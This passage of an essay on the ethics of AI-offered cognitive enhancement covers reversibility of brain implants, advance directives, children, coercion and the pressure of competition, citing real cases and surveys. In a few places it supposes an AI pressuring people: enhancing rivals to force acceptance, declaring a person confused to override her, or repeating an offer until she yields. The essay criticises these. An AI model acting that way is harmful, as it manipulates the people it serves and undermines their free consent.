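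A person's outlook is even harder to restore. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a 2021 *New Yorker* article by Christine Kenneally, describes a French study of people whose implants had worked well. Two years after the operation, 65% had seen their marriage or relationship break down, and 64% wanted to leave their careers. The philosopher Frederic Gilbert, who has interviewed many people with brain implants, suspects that those whose marriages broke down had built their relationships around their illness. Switching off the current wouldn't restore a patient's marriage, though it might bring back her tremor.

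Researchers disagree about how common such estrangement is. The Parkinson's patients in *Parkinson’s Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life* didn't mind having a device in their brain, and tended to feel more like the people they had been before the disease. Participants in *Becoming more oneself?*, a study of people who had deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, had more mixed experiences. Some regarded certain changes as alien to them, and one said of a sudden increase in libido that it "really wasn't me". Clinicians replying to Gilbert in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* stress that Parkinson's disease itself alters mood and personality, so changes caused by the illness may be wrongly attributed to the implant. Randomised trials could separate the two effects, but *Does Personality Change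 Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) reports a lack of them. Asking patients doesn't settle the question either, because according to *Losing Meaning*, some insist that they haven't changed at all while their families say they have. It seems that some people do feel estranged from themselves, and that nobody knows how many.

Rita Leggett's case is better documented. She had had epilepsy since birth. In 2010, a surgeon in Melbourne gave her an experimental implant made by NeuroVista. It warned her about fifteen minutes before a seizure, which gave her time to take medication, and the seizures stopped. She told Kenneally that she and the device "became one". In 2013 the company ran out of money, and her neurologist told her that the implant would have to come out. Her husband looked into a second mortgage so that she could keep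 it, but she reluctantly agreed to the operation. She still wept about it six years later. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023), which is based on interviews over six years with a patient from the same trial, reports persistent trauma after the removal.

The surgeons removed the device, and Leggett again had no warning of her seizures. In that sense they reversed the change, but she couldn't get back the outlook of someone who had never had that warning.

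Hannah Galvin, a patient in the same trial, hated her implant. It kept flashing warnings because she was having up to a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about, and she became depressed. She was enormously relieved when it was removed, but she couldn't unlearn what she had learned from it. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the trial's fifteen patients, and four of them said the device had given them more confidence or control. Only two reported that it had changed their sense of who they were, and their experiences were nearly opposite, so an AI that had studied only the average patient would have predicted neither.

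People can also lose the ability while keeping the device. The Argus II, a retinal implant made by the company Second Sight, gave blind people crude vision. In an *IEEE Spectrum* investigation quoted by Science Friday, Barbara Campbell describes her implant shutting down as she changed trains in the New York subway, after four years of use. *Brain-computer interface commercialization* recounts that the company paused all technical support in 2020, which left some users blind again, though they hadn't asked for the change to be undone. *Orphan medical devices* (Akodad, Haon and colleagues, 2026) treats the Argus II as a prominent example of a device that came to market without safeguards to keep it working for existing users.

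### What a way back is worth

Even an imperfect way back can be very valuable. Suppose that, by Ana's present values, a change has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −12. If she can't undo it, its expected value, meaning the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is only slightly positive:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−12) = 1.2

Now suppose she can try the change first and go back to 0 if it turns out badly. The time and trouble of the trial count as a loss of 1 for her.

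0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5

Being able to go back makes the offer about four times as good. It could also change her answer. At even odds, the irreversible change would be worth −1, so she should refuse it, while the trial would be worth 4.

This assumes that everyone for whom the change goes badly wants to reverse it. But the change may remove the wish. If half of them no longer want to go back, they stay at −12, and the trial is worth much less:

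0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × (−12) + 0.2 × 0 − 1 = 2.6

If the rest go back but miss what they had, as Leggett did, and so end up at −3 instead of 0, the figure drops to 2. If nobody wanted to go back, the trial would be worth 0.2, which is worse than accepting the irreversible change, because Ana would be giving something up for an option to reverse the change that she would never use.

If Ana is happy to stay, she probably isn't at −12 by her new values, but how much those values should count depends on how she weighs her present self against her future one. Vooijs and colleagues mention a real case in which DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder did nothing for a woman's disorder but made her noticeably happier. She asked her doctors to leave it on. If Ana's course didn't improve her reasoning but left her delighted with life, she might also ask to keep its effects, and the AI would have trouble deciding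 whether the course had failed.

The simplest way to recover the lost value is to have the trial end automatically. Pugh describes a Parkinson's patient whose stimulator made him manic and mentally incompetent, but who was physically disabled without it. When his doctors switched it off, he became competent again and could choose between living in a nursing home with the stimulator off and living in a psychiatric ward with it on. He chose the psychiatric ward. The choice is startling, but he had experienced both conditions and made it while the stimulator wasn't affecting his mind.

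Ana's AI could do something similar if the first version of the course wore off after six weeks. She would then decide about the rest as something close to her old self, with some memory of what the course had been like. This wouldn't fully solve Paul's problem about choosing an experience one can't picture, since Ana might remember following a brilliant argument but no longer be able to follow it. She would still know far more than she did before, though such a short trial might not show her everything, since the benefits could take a year to arrive.

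### Ana's earlier instruction

Suppose Ana takes the fast version of the course, without pauses, because she wants to get it over with. Beforehand, she leaves the AI a written instruction to reverse the changes if she ever cares less than half as much about the choir as she does now, whatever she says at the time. A year later she has stopped singing. The AI reminds her of the instruction, and she tells it to leave her alone.

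Philosophers call an instruction like this a *Ulysses contract*. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Some people with bipolar disorder make similar arrangements with their doctors, asking for treatment during a future manic episode even if they refuse it then. In a British survey that Tania Gergel and colleagues published in 2021, 82% of 565 people with the disorder supported such arrangements. Most supporters explained that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill.

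That explanation doesn't fit Ana. If the course worked, she thinks more clearly now than when she wrote the instruction. Another difference is that Ulysses's madness ends once the ship has passed the island, and he can then say whether the crew did the right thing, whereas Ana's new outlook may last for the rest of her life. If the AI reversed it, the restored Ana would probably be grateful, but the enhanced Ana was also glad of her change, and people tend to approve of whatever change produced them.

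The best-known dispute about such instructions concerns dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed to be one of the happiest people her visitor had ever met. She enjoyed peanut butter sandwiches and kept painting the same picture. Dworkin imagines that years earlier she signed a document refusing life-saving treatment if she became demented, and that she now catches pneumonia. He thinks her doctors should let her die. He distinguishes *experiential* interests, in having a pleasant time, from *critical* interests, in living the kind of life one believes to be good. Margo still has experiential interests, but she can no longer form views about what makes her life good as a whole, so he thinks her earlier views should govern.

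Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that this gives too much power to someone who had never been demented. The woman who signed may have expected to be miserable and turned out to be content, and she lost the ability to revise the document just as she was learning what the condition was like. Dresser also doubts that most people care as much as Dworkin supposes about giving their lives a consistent shape. She thinks the doctors should treat the pneumonia because the woman is enjoying her life now.

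Dworkin would honour Margo's instruction because she can no longer judge her life as a whole. The enhanced Ana can do so better than before, so his argument favours listening to her rather than following her earlier instruction. Dresser's argument does too, since the enhanced Ana is content and has learned something that her earlier self couldn't know. English law is consistent with both arguments, since it lets a person withdraw an advance refusal of treatment at any time while she has the capacity to do so.

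To enforce the instruction, the AI would have to sedate a competent woman who was calmly explaining why she didn't want it to touch her brain. That would wrong her for the same reason that enhancing her by force would have, even though she had once signed a form. Vooijs and colleagues cite Gilbert and others who argue that consent to putting an implant in isn't consent to taking it out, so doctors need to ask twice. Some of them go further and say that a patient who has merged with her device is a new legal person. That further claim seems unnecessary, because a competent patient can refuse any operation, including a removal, whether or not she is the same person who agreed to the first one.

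The answer changes if the course leaves Ana cheerful and trusting, but unable to compare two options or remember why she is choosing between them. Suppose she likes being this way and doesn't want to go back. Dworkin's reasoning now supports her earlier instruction, and Dresser's main worry is weaker than it was for Margo, because reversing the course would restore Ana's judgement instead of ending her life. If the reversal was safe and wouldn't terrify her, the AI should go ahead. But somebody independent would have to assess whether she was still competent, or the AI could get its way by declaring her confused.

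A short trial with a fixed end can also bind the enhanced Ana, even if she begs in the fifth week to keep her new mind. She would lose it only briefly, since she could ask for it back a month later, and letting a dose wear off is less invasive than operating on her. It would still be a loss to her at the time, so the longer the trial lasted, the harder it would be to justify ending it against her will.

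This leaves Ana unprotected in one of the cases she probably fears most, where she stays perfectly competent but stops loving her daughter. Her daughter would have a strong complaint, and a mother keeps her obligations to her child whatever she feels, but those obligations don't include submitting to brain surgery. The AI can show the enhanced Ana what she once wrote and ask her to read it properly. If that doesn't move her, it is too late. Most of Ana's protection therefore has to come from the limits she sets before the course begins.

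For the same reason, the enhanced Ana is the person who may ask for the change to be undone, and she shouldn't have to prove that it harmed her. Her friend Marta can ask for an assessment but can't order a reversal. The families of some of the patients Gilbert met grieved for the person they used to know, and their grief deserves sympathy but doesn't give them authority over the decision. If Ana asks to go back, refusing because the AI thinks she is making a mistake would be hard paternalism. If the reversal would itself be permanent, the AI could reasonably ask her to confirm the request a few weeks later, since she might have had a terrible month. If she could easily be enhanced again, it should reverse the change without asking her to wait.

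### Good changes that nobody can undo

Learning to read is permanent for nearly everyone. In 1935 the psychologist John Ridley Stroop asked people to name the colours of printed inks. They took about three-quarters longer when the inks spelled the names of other colours, because they couldn't help reading the words. Reading also changes what people care about, yet nobody thinks schools should delay teaching it until it can be reversed.

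This is a good objection to any rule that forbids irreversible change, but the calculation above already allows for it. If the chance of a bad outcome were 1% instead of 40%, the irreversible change would be worth 9.78 and the reversible trial 8.9, so the irreversible change would be the better choice. The trial is better only when the chance of a bad outcome is above one in twelve, given these numbers and assuming everyone who did badly went back. Billions of people have learned to read and very few regret it, but nobody has taken Ana's course. After a few thousand people had taken it and lived with the results for ten years, she might sensibly decide to skip the trial.

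Being able to reverse a choice can also make a person less happy with it. In experiments that Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert published in 2002, photography students chose one of their prints to keep. Those who could still swap it over the next few days ended up liking their print less than those who couldn't, and people didn't predict this effect. If Ana asked herself every morning whether to reverse her enhancement, she might never settle into her new life. It would be better for her to consider it only at her scheduled reviews, knowing that she could act sooner if something went badly wrong.

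Refusing can be irreversible as well. If the course works only on people under fifty, Ana has five years left to change her mind. Even without an age limit, if she accepts at sixty, her daughter will have finished school and Ana will be too late to help with the physics homework. Putting off a decision can have the same effect as refusing. A woman who delays having children until she is sure may become unable to have them without ever having decided against it.

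In most cases, though, the AI controls whether a refusal is final. If it leaves the offer open, Ana can say no today and yes in three years, when she will know how the first volunteers are doing. The AI shouldn't try to hurry her by withdrawing the offer. If there is a biological deadline, the AI should tell her the date and how sure it is of that date.

### Children

So far, people have been deciding about changes to themselves. Suppose Ana's daughter is eight, and the AI says the course works best on young brains. The daughter isn't old enough to consent, and she will live with Ana's decision for much longer than Ana will.

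In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), Joel Feinberg argued that children have some rights "in trust". An eight-year-old can't yet choose a career or a religion, but adults can violate her right to choose one later by closing off her options now. He discussed the Amish parents who won a US Supreme Court case in 1972 allowing them to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. An Amish farmer may need no further schooling, but a child who stops at fourteen will find it hard to become a doctor.

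Feinberg's principle seems to favour enhancing the daughter, since a better memory would be useful in almost any life. But the course also changes what people care about, and a child with a great gift for abstract thought and no interest in other children might have fewer lives open to her in practice. The principle also can't require parents to keep every option open, because practising the violin takes time away from gymnastics, and a child whose parents refused to choose anything for her would end up good at nothing. The principle works better as a warning against closing off large parts of life without a strong reason.

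Jürgen Habermas's objection to designing children, in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), depends on reversibility. A teenager can reject the ambitions her father raised her with, but she can't free herself in the same way from a gene he picked. Habermas fears that she would no longer see herself as the sole author of her life or as the equal of the people who designed her. Schaefer and colleagues reply that an embryo has no decision for anyone to override, but this doesn't answer his objection, because he is worried about the adult the embryo will become.

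He probably overstates the contrast. A girl brought up speaking only Hungarian can't change her mother tongue by arguing against it, and some adults never lose a fear of hell they acquired at six. Still, the objection gives parents a reason to prefer a tablet that wears off to a genetic change, since the daughter could stop taking it at eighteen. She would still have only part of what Ana has, because there is a record of Ana's old outlook if Ana wants it back. Her daughter would have no adult outlook from before the enhancement to return to, and would be judging the tablet with a mind that had grown up on it.

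If waiting does little harm, then, Ana and the AI should wait until the daughter can decide for herself. She will have more of a say at fifteen than at eight. But sometimes waiting does a lot of harm. Children who are born deaf usually learn to speak much better if they receive cochlear implants in their first couple of years, so waiting until a child is eighteen would largely make the decision for her. Her parents have to decide on her behalf, and they can leave her more options by teaching her sign language too. But an ordinary memory doesn't close off opportunities the way deafness closes off some. If the course would be only 10% less effective at eighteen, the AI should not give it to Ana's daughter now.

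### Upkeep and exit

Ana's right to choose between keeping her new mind and going back means little unless the equipment keeps working and someone can perform the reversal. Whoever offers the course therefore takes on duties that last for the rest of her life.

Some developers of neural implants would dispute this. One developer interviewed in *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants* called withdrawing a device after an early trial a grey area, because researchers tell participants many times that they may get no personal benefit, and they agree anyway. That is a fair point about a small trial that couldn't happen otherwise. But Leggett's story suggests that people can't foresee how much a device will come to matter to them, so a warning beforehand doesn't make the loss acceptable. A warning is an even weaker excuse when an AI offers enhancement to a healthy woman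 who didn't ask for it.

The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of Neurotechnologies* (2025) is more demanding. Its signatories commit to using the best available practices to make implants reversible, and to ensuring that somebody takes responsibility for keeping them working for life. They also promise to promote the availability of spare parts and detailed technical information for devices that go out of production. The charter isn't binding, but following it would rule out an implant for Ana at present, because signatories are asked to prevent invasive enhancement of people without a medical condition until there are full safety standards and a European consensus.

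Sandberg points out in *Your eyes will be discontinued* that a bankrupt company can't keep a promise of lifelong support, so telling it that it has a moral duty to do so doesn't help patients. He recommends a strong right to repair and open technical standards so that others can take over maintenance, but admits that maintaining a complex device may still cost more than patients can afford. Akodad and colleagues propose compulsory "exit-insurance" to protect patients when a manufacturer leaves the market.

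Ana's AI may be far more competent than Second Sight, but its operator could go bankrupt, a government could switch it off, or a newer model with different priorities could replace it. Before the first stage, someone other than the AI should hold the designs, the spare parts, the records of Ana's old brain and enough money for decades of maintenance. At least one independent clinic should also have practised the reversal. The money has to cover removal too, because a person who can afford maintenance but not removal isn't free to stop. Vooijs and colleagues cite a mean cost of about $12,700 for removing a single DBS system, and reversing Ana's whole course of enhancement would presumably cost much more.

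The AI should also tell her what to expect if she has the change undone. It might be able to promise that the implant will come out safely, think it 90% likely that her memory would return to its old level, and have no idea whether she would love the choir again. If it calls the enhancement "reversible" without giving her all three forecasts, she may agree to something quite different from what it is offering.

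## Pressure to accept, and the right to say no

Ana could understand all three forecasts, dislike them, and accept anyway because most of her colleagues have. Nobody would have lied to her or forced her. But if she said yes only because the consequences of saying no were too serious, she might wonder how free her choice had been.

### Threats and offers

In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by what happens to a person who refuses. Refusing a threat leaves her worse off than if nobody had proposed anything, while refusing an offer doesn't. A robber with a gun is making a threat, because his victim would otherwise have kept both her money and her life. A shop selling a bicycle for £200 is making an offer.

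Sometimes it is hard to say what would otherwise have happened. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a favour. The proposal is an offer compared with what the owner usually does, but a threat compared with what he ought to do, which is not to beat anyone. Calling it a threat seems more accurate.

Alan Wertheimer developed this moral standard in a 1987 book, also called *Coercion*. He thought a proposal coerces someone only if it leaves her no reasonable alternative *and* it would be wrong for the proposer to do what he says he will do if she refuses. So people can freely accept an offer even when they have no reasonable alternative. For example, a surgeon who tells a man he will die unless she amputates his leg leaves him no reasonable alternative, but she isn't coercing him, and his consent is valid.

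By this test, the AI would be coercing Ana if it told her that, unless she took the course, it would stop giving her help she was entitled to and relied on, but not if it made the offer and otherwise carried on as before.

The case is harder to judge if the AI has already enhanced everyone Ana competes with. Refusing now puts her at a much greater disadvantage than it used to, and the AI caused that, whereas the surgeon didn't cause the disease in the man's leg. Under Wertheimer's test, this would probably still be an offer, because competing with someone doesn't usually wrong them. For example, a baker who opens a better shop across the road doesn't coerce the old baker into buying a new oven.

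But it matters whether the AI deliberately made refusing worse for someone. If a court lets a prisoner go home three years early for accepting brain stimulation, and his full sentence is just, the court is making him an offer. A government that lengthened everyone's sentence to get more prisoners to accept would be threatening them. An AI that enhanced Ana's colleagues to get her to accept would be acting like that government.

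According to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026), António Guterres recommended in August 2026 that states prohibit compulsory or coercive neurotechnology in the administration of justice, including devices that alter brain activity. He also wants states to require consent that a person can withdraw. The right to withdraw protects a prisoner less if using it means returning to his cell.

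### Two colleagues and one promotion

Even if none of the AI's offers are coercive, everyone who accepts can end up worse off. Suppose Ana and her colleague Viktor want the same promotion. For each of them, being ahead of the other is worth 4, being behind is worth -3, and being level is worth 0. Taking the course subtracts 1, mostly because they will stop enjoying some things.

| | Viktor refuses | Viktor accepts |
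|---|---|---|
| Ana refuses | Ana 0, Viktor 0 | Ana −3, Viktor +3 |
| Ana accepts | Ana +3, Viktor −3 | Ana −1, Viktor −1 |

If Viktor refuses, Ana gets 3 by accepting and 0 by refusing. If he accepts, she gets −1 by accepting and −3 by refusing. Whatever he does, she does better by accepting, and the same is true of him. So they both accept and get −1 each, although they would each have got 0 if both had refused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both were competent and well informed, and nobody pressured them, so their decisions would satisfy the rules for individual consent.

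Here a better mind is purely a *positional good*, one whose worth to its holder depends on having more of it than others. That is too pessimistic about intelligence. If Ana reasons better, she may redesign a process that has wasted Viktor's afternoons for years, and enhanced scientists may find treatments that both of them need. So let each person's enhancement also bring the other a benefit of 2:

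| | Viktor refuses | Viktor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ana refuses | Ana 0, Viktor 0 | Ana −1, Viktor +3 |
| Ana accepts | Ana +3, Viktor −1 | Ana +1, Viktor +1 |

Accepting is still better for Ana whatever Viktor does: she gets 3 instead of 0 if he refuses, and 1 instead of −1 if he accepts. So again they both accept, but this time each ends up at +1, which is better than the 0 they would get if both refused. The enhancement makes them both better off if the benefit to the other person is more than 1, and worse off if it is less.

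Ana and Viktor behave the same way in both tables, so an AI that offered everyone the course and saw everyone accept wouldn't know from that whether it had helped them. It couldn't defend itself by pointing out that they all agreed.

The benefit can also be large enough on average and still leave someone worse off. Suppose the burden of taking the course is 2.5 for Ana, because she loves the choir, and 1 for Viktor, as before. Each still brings the other a benefit of 2. Once Viktor accepts, Ana gets −1 by refusing and −0.5 by accepting, so she accepts. Viktor ends up 1 better off and Ana 0.5 worse off than if the AI had made no offer to either of them. If Ana's burden were more than 3, she would refuse and end up at −1.

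### Why individual consent isn't enough

The economist Thomas Schelling described a real case of this kind in 1973. Most professional ice hockey players went without helmets, partly because a helmet might put them at a slight disadvantage, yet many would have welcomed a rule that made everyone wear one. Because each player's choice depended on what the others were doing, it didn't show which rule he wanted.

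Before it offers enhancement to everyone, an AI should therefore ask people whether they would take the course if their colleagues could take it too, and whether they would rather live in a world where all of them could or where none of them could. If most people say they would take it but would rather nobody could, they are probably in the position the first table describes.

The AI shouldn't then settle the matter itself by adding up the answers, since people disagree about how to weigh Viktor's gain against Ana's loss. A public body that people can argue with and vote out should decide, and it should decide only whether the AI makes the offer. A majority might open the course to everyone, but it couldn't enrol Ana without her consent, because she still has the authority to decide about her own mind.

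Someone could object that society doesn't normally let people vote on whether their rivals may improve themselves. In *On Liberty*, Mill observed that whoever wins a competitive examination gains from other people's loss, and he thought the losers have no right to protection unless the winner used force or fraud. His reason was that open competition serves the general interest. That is true in the second table and false in the first, so we can't use his argument to determine which kind of competition an enhancement would create.

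A better objection is that a ban would also stop people who don't care about getting ahead. Ana might want the course only so she can follow her daughter's physics. Where possible, it would be better to reduce the rewards for getting ahead. If Ana's employer chose between equally qualified people by lot instead of by small differences in performance, being slightly ahead would matter much less, and she and Viktor could decide about the course on its merits.

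The AI could also help people keep agreements. If Ana and Viktor promised each other to refuse enhancement, each could gain 3 by secretly breaking the promise. If the AI were the only supplier, it could accept a joint instruction not to enhance either of them unless both agreed. This arrangement would stop working once a second supplier appeared. It would also need a way to end it, because otherwise Viktor could veto Ana's enhancement forever.

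### How people feel about it

Pressure matters most if many people would rather decline enhancement. In the slogan experiment, from a 2008 paper by Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin, people were reluctant to enhance traits they saw as fundamental to who they are, such as kindness and empathy. They minded much less about enhancing their memory.

This preference is awkward given Ana and Viktor's game. A better memory helps a person win a promotion, while greater kindness mostly benefits the people around her. An AI that just gave people what they asked for might therefore produce much rivalry and little benefit to others. The distinction isn't exact, since a doctor's good memory also benefits her patients.

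Cuong Dinh, Stacey Humphries and Anjan Chatterjee found in a 2020 study that public opinion on cognitive enhancement also depends on the circumstances. So an overall approval rate could mislead an AI deciding whether to offer a particular enhancement to a particular group.

A few surveys have asked about pressure directly. In 2008, the journal *Nature* informally polled 1,400 readers. Most wanted to restrict enhancement drugs for healthy children, but a third said they would feel pressure to give the drugs to their own children if other children at school were taking them. The readers chose to take part, so they may not be typical even of scientists.

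In late 2021, the Pew Research Center asked a much better sample of 10,260 American adults about a brain implant that would let healthy people process information far more quickly and accurately. Only 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, 56% thought it would be bad, and 78% said they wouldn't want one. About six in ten expected that people would feel pressure to get an implant if it became widely available.

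These answers are guesses about an implant that doesn't exist. People may overestimate how firmly they would refuse it, and their answers would probably change once they had met someone who had one. But most don't want the implant, and most expect its spread to make refusing harder, as we would expect if they feared ending up among the people in the first table.

### Surgeons and pilots

The pressure is greatest at work, where it can come with a moral argument. Surgeons ought to take reasonable steps to avoid harming their patients. If a safe drug would make a surgeon less likely to make a mistake, taking it seems to be one of those steps, and refusing seems a bit like refusing to wash her hands.

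Some surgeons already take drugs to enhance their thinking. In a German study that Andreas Franke and colleagues published in 2013, 8.9% of about 1,100 surgeons admitted in an anonymous questionnaire that they had used a prescription or illicit drug this way. The estimate rose to 19.9% with a questioning method that hides each person's answer even from the researchers.

The evidence that patients benefit when doctors take cognitive enhancers is poor. Colin Sugden and colleagues (2012) kept 39 doctors awake overnight and gave them either modafinil or a placebo. Those on modafinil did better on some tests of planning, working memory and attention, but no better on a simulated surgical task. It would be unfair to blame a surgeon for refusing a drug that doesn't measurably help her operate.

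Ana's course would be much stronger. If it cut a surgeon's rate of fatal mistakes from two in a thousand operations to one, a surgeon who did 300 operations a year and refused it would cause about one extra death every three years. Her patients have a stake in her decision that nobody has in Ana's. A hospital that required the course wouldn't be acting paternalistically, because it would be protecting her patients.

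Airlines make short-sighted pilots wear glasses, and few people think this violates their autonomy. But a pilot can take his glasses off at home, whereas the enhancement course would also change how the surgeon felt about her friends and her evenings. A hospital has no business arranging that. She has a duty to her patients to operate safely or not at all, but that duty doesn't extend to holding particular values.

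The hospital could also prevent those deaths by shortening shifts or adding a second surgeon. And an AI clever enough to design the course could probably watch an operation and warn her before she made a mistake. So by the time such a strong enhancement exists, requiring it may have become unnecessary.

If nothing else worked, the hospital could set a performance standard and let surgeons decide how to meet it. This is fairer than requiring enhancement, because an unusually good surgeon could pass without it. The standard would be a sham if the hospital set it so high that only enhanced surgeons could pass, for no reason that mattered to patients. Even a standard that patients' needs justified would put a surgeon who has trained for twenty years in a very hard position if she could not meet it without enhancement, and telling her that she is free to leave would show her little respect.

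### Soldiers

Soldiers are less free to refuse enhancement than surgeons, since they can't simply resign and their superiors may order them to do things that would be unacceptable in a civilian job. The US Air Force has given pilots dextroamphetamine to keep them awake on long missions. It described the pills as voluntary and asked pilots to sign a consent form. But according to the form, a commander could treat a pilot who declined as unfit to fly a given mission.

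Wertheimer's test partly explains this. Nobody has a right to fly a bomber while half asleep, so a commander may ground a tired pilot. But if he grounds a rested pilot for refusing enhancement, or if a pilot who declines twice never gets another good posting, then a pilot who signed the consent form was hardly free to refuse.

Armies also compete, which puts countries in Ana and Viktor's position. The Belfer Center's *Augmentation Nation* warns that China and Russia are accelerating work on human augmentation in ways that could erode America's lead. Chinese and Russian officials can presumably make the same case about the United States. Each country might do better by enhancing its soldiers whatever the others did, yet all of them might end up no safer, with soldiers bearing the burden of enhancement.

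Devices that read the brain would make refusing even harder. Sternstein (2026), in *AI-powered military neurotech*, reports that some scientists worry AI may become able to monitor a soldier's mental state before anyone can protect the data from misuse. A sergeant who could see which soldiers felt reluctant could single them out for pressure.

An aligned AI should not count an officer's order as a soldier's consent. It should ask the soldier herself, and decline to supply the enhancement if she would face punishment for saying no.

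### Cognitive liberty and mental integrity

Such a soldier would be defending what lawyers have begun to describe as *cognitive liberty*, the claimed right to control one's own mind, both to change it and to keep others from changing it. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz argued for both parts of this right in 2013.

Andorno (2025), in *Analysis of the existing European human rights framework*, a report for the Council of Europe, accepts only the right to refuse enhancement. He argues that a right to enhancement would oblige the state to help provide it, which would burden public health systems that are already short of money. He adds that such a right would give enhanced people an unfair advantage in getting jobs, much as doping does in sport.

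But a right to alter one's own mind needn't include a right to have the state pay for it. The right to marry, for example, doesn't require the government to find anyone a spouse. Ana could be entitled to take the course without interference even if nobody had a duty to supply it. Andorno's worry about unfair advantage is relevant to this more modest right, but Ana and Viktor's case shows that the worry is stronger for some enhancements than for others.

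Scholars disagree about what a related right, *mental integrity*, covers. Some define it broadly, to include any reading or altering of the mind without consent. Andorno prefers to limit it to psychological harm, by analogy with bodily injury. Under Andorno's definition, if Tomas's sister secretly gave him a drug that improved his thinking and did him no harm, she would violate his cognitive liberty but not his mental integrity. An AI that wanted to respect people would therefore have to attend to both rights.

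European law may already protect Tomas. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees respect for private life. The Council of Europe's *Report of the Rapporteurs Workshop on Human Rights and Neurotechnologies* (2026) summarises a discussion of the article, including the view that, if it protects autonomy, it applies even when an intervention against someone's will improves their psychological wellbeing. The report records speakers' opinions, not the Council's policy, but this view seems right.

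Other protections are poorly suited to a well-meaning AI. An international covenant forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to choose a religion or belief. Andorno points out that the UN Human Rights Committee read this in 1993 as a ban on threats of physical force or legal punishment. An AI that changed people's beliefs by altering their brains without threatening anyone might not violate the covenant.

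Bublitz and the legal philosopher Reinhard Merkel tried to fill this gap in *Crimes Against Minds* (2014). They distinguish *indirect* interventions, which people perceive through their senses and can usually think about, from *direct* ones, such as drugs and electrodes, which act on the brain without going through perception. They argue that direct interventions without consent are normally wrong because people have so little control over their effects. They think the law should be more tolerant of indirect ones, since ordinary conversation would be impossible if influencing people required permission.

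The philosopher Neil Levy doubts that it matters in itself whether an influence works through the senses or acts directly on the nervous system. A supermarket that pipes the smell of fresh bread to its customers reaches them through their senses without giving them a reason to buy anything. A painkiller acts directly on the nervous system, yet it may help someone think more clearly. The person's degree of control seems to be what matters, and the route of influence is only a rough guide to that.

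The distinction between direct and indirect methods still supports one useful rule, that an AI may never intervene directly without consent. This rule is easy to follow and easy to check. But it doesn't make everything an AI does by talking acceptable, because an AI that could persuade almost anyone would leave people with hardly any control, even though its method was indirect.

Some systems will do both at once. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's September 2026 statement *Governing neuro-AI*, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies warns that AI combined with neurotechnology could infer people's mental states, personalise its influence and shape their thinking through continuous feedback. If Ana wore such a device, it could read her reaction to each sentence and then adjust either the next sentence or her brain.

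### What the new rules require

Governments have started to write rules about pressure to use neurotechnology. In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. According to a guide by the Canadian, German and British national commissions, the Recommendation rules out explicit and implicit coercion. Employers may introduce neurotechnology only after consulting workers and deciding jointly with them. Each worker has to opt in and can opt out at any time. Healthy children shouldn't use it to improve their performance, and laws on enhancement mustn't worsen inequality, lead to discrimination or compromise human dignity.

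Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, a summary by lawyers at the firm Covington, says that states should prohibit any direct or indirect pressure on people to use enhancement, and should work out which uses are acceptable, which should be prohibited and which need strict conditions. UNESCO's Recommendation isn't legally binding.

Member states can't fully enforce a ban on indirect pressure and also let everybody enhance as they please. The national commissions count peer pressure among schoolchildren as implicit coercion. Even if a state stops head teachers from requiring headsets, a girl may still feel pressure when she notices that her classmates now finish before she does. If the enhancement works and people compete, the only way to remove that pressure completely is to restrict the enhancement.

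Andorno proposes that the law should not treat an employee's consent to a device as free if refusing would bring her any detriment. This clearly covers dismissal. But Ana also suffers a detriment if Viktor takes the course, does better work and gets promoted for it, even though her employer hasn't punished her. A workable version would let employers reward good work but forbid them to reward enhancement itself or to ask who has had it.

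Andorno also recommends caution in authorising enhancement devices for healthy people, and wants states to prevent a social divide between those who enhance themselves and those who can't or choose not to. The Council of Europe workshop report is less specific about enhancement, but it recognises that people often can't meaningfully refuse neurotechnology at school or at work, and that some of the problems are collective. It also warns that the European Court of Human Rights hears individual complaints, after the event and as a last resort. If Ana complained about losing to Viktor, the judges might well find that nobody had violated her rights.

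RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations come closest to addressing this difficulty in their recommendations of November 2026. According to Nexithon Technologies, these include protecting the right to refuse and asking, for each use, which ability it affects, who benefits, who carries the risk and whether people can really refuse. The two organisations single out schools, workplaces and defence as settings where people depend on someone more powerful. They also list coercion in competitive settings as a problem that no existing framework handles. Nexithon Technologies adds that they don't name any employer, school or military unit that already uses brain-computer interfaces for enhancement, so for now the problem is a forecast.

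*Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists five recommendations from the European Group on Ethics, which concern data protection, responsible development, protection against disproportionate control, public oversight and a review of EU law. None mentions enhancement or refusal.

Binding law is even narrower. Nexithon Technologies reports that, starting in January 2027, California will bar employers from using AI-enabled workplace tools to collect workers' neural data, with exceptions for safety and some defence and aerospace work. That would stop Ana's boss from using such tools to collect her neural data, but it wouldn't stop him from calling the course optional while promoting only people who had taken it.

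### Asking again

An AI can put pressure on Ana without any help from her employer, just by repeating the offer. Suppose that on any given day there is a 5% chance that she would say yes for a reason unrelated to the merits of the course, such as a humiliating meeting. If the AI asks once, that risk is 5%. If it asks every month for five years, it asks 60 times, and the chance that it catches her on at least one such day is about 95%:

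1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

If it asks once a year, the chance is about 23%. These figures are too high if refusing makes her firmer, as it does for many people. But the basic problem remains that the questions would end only if she said yes.

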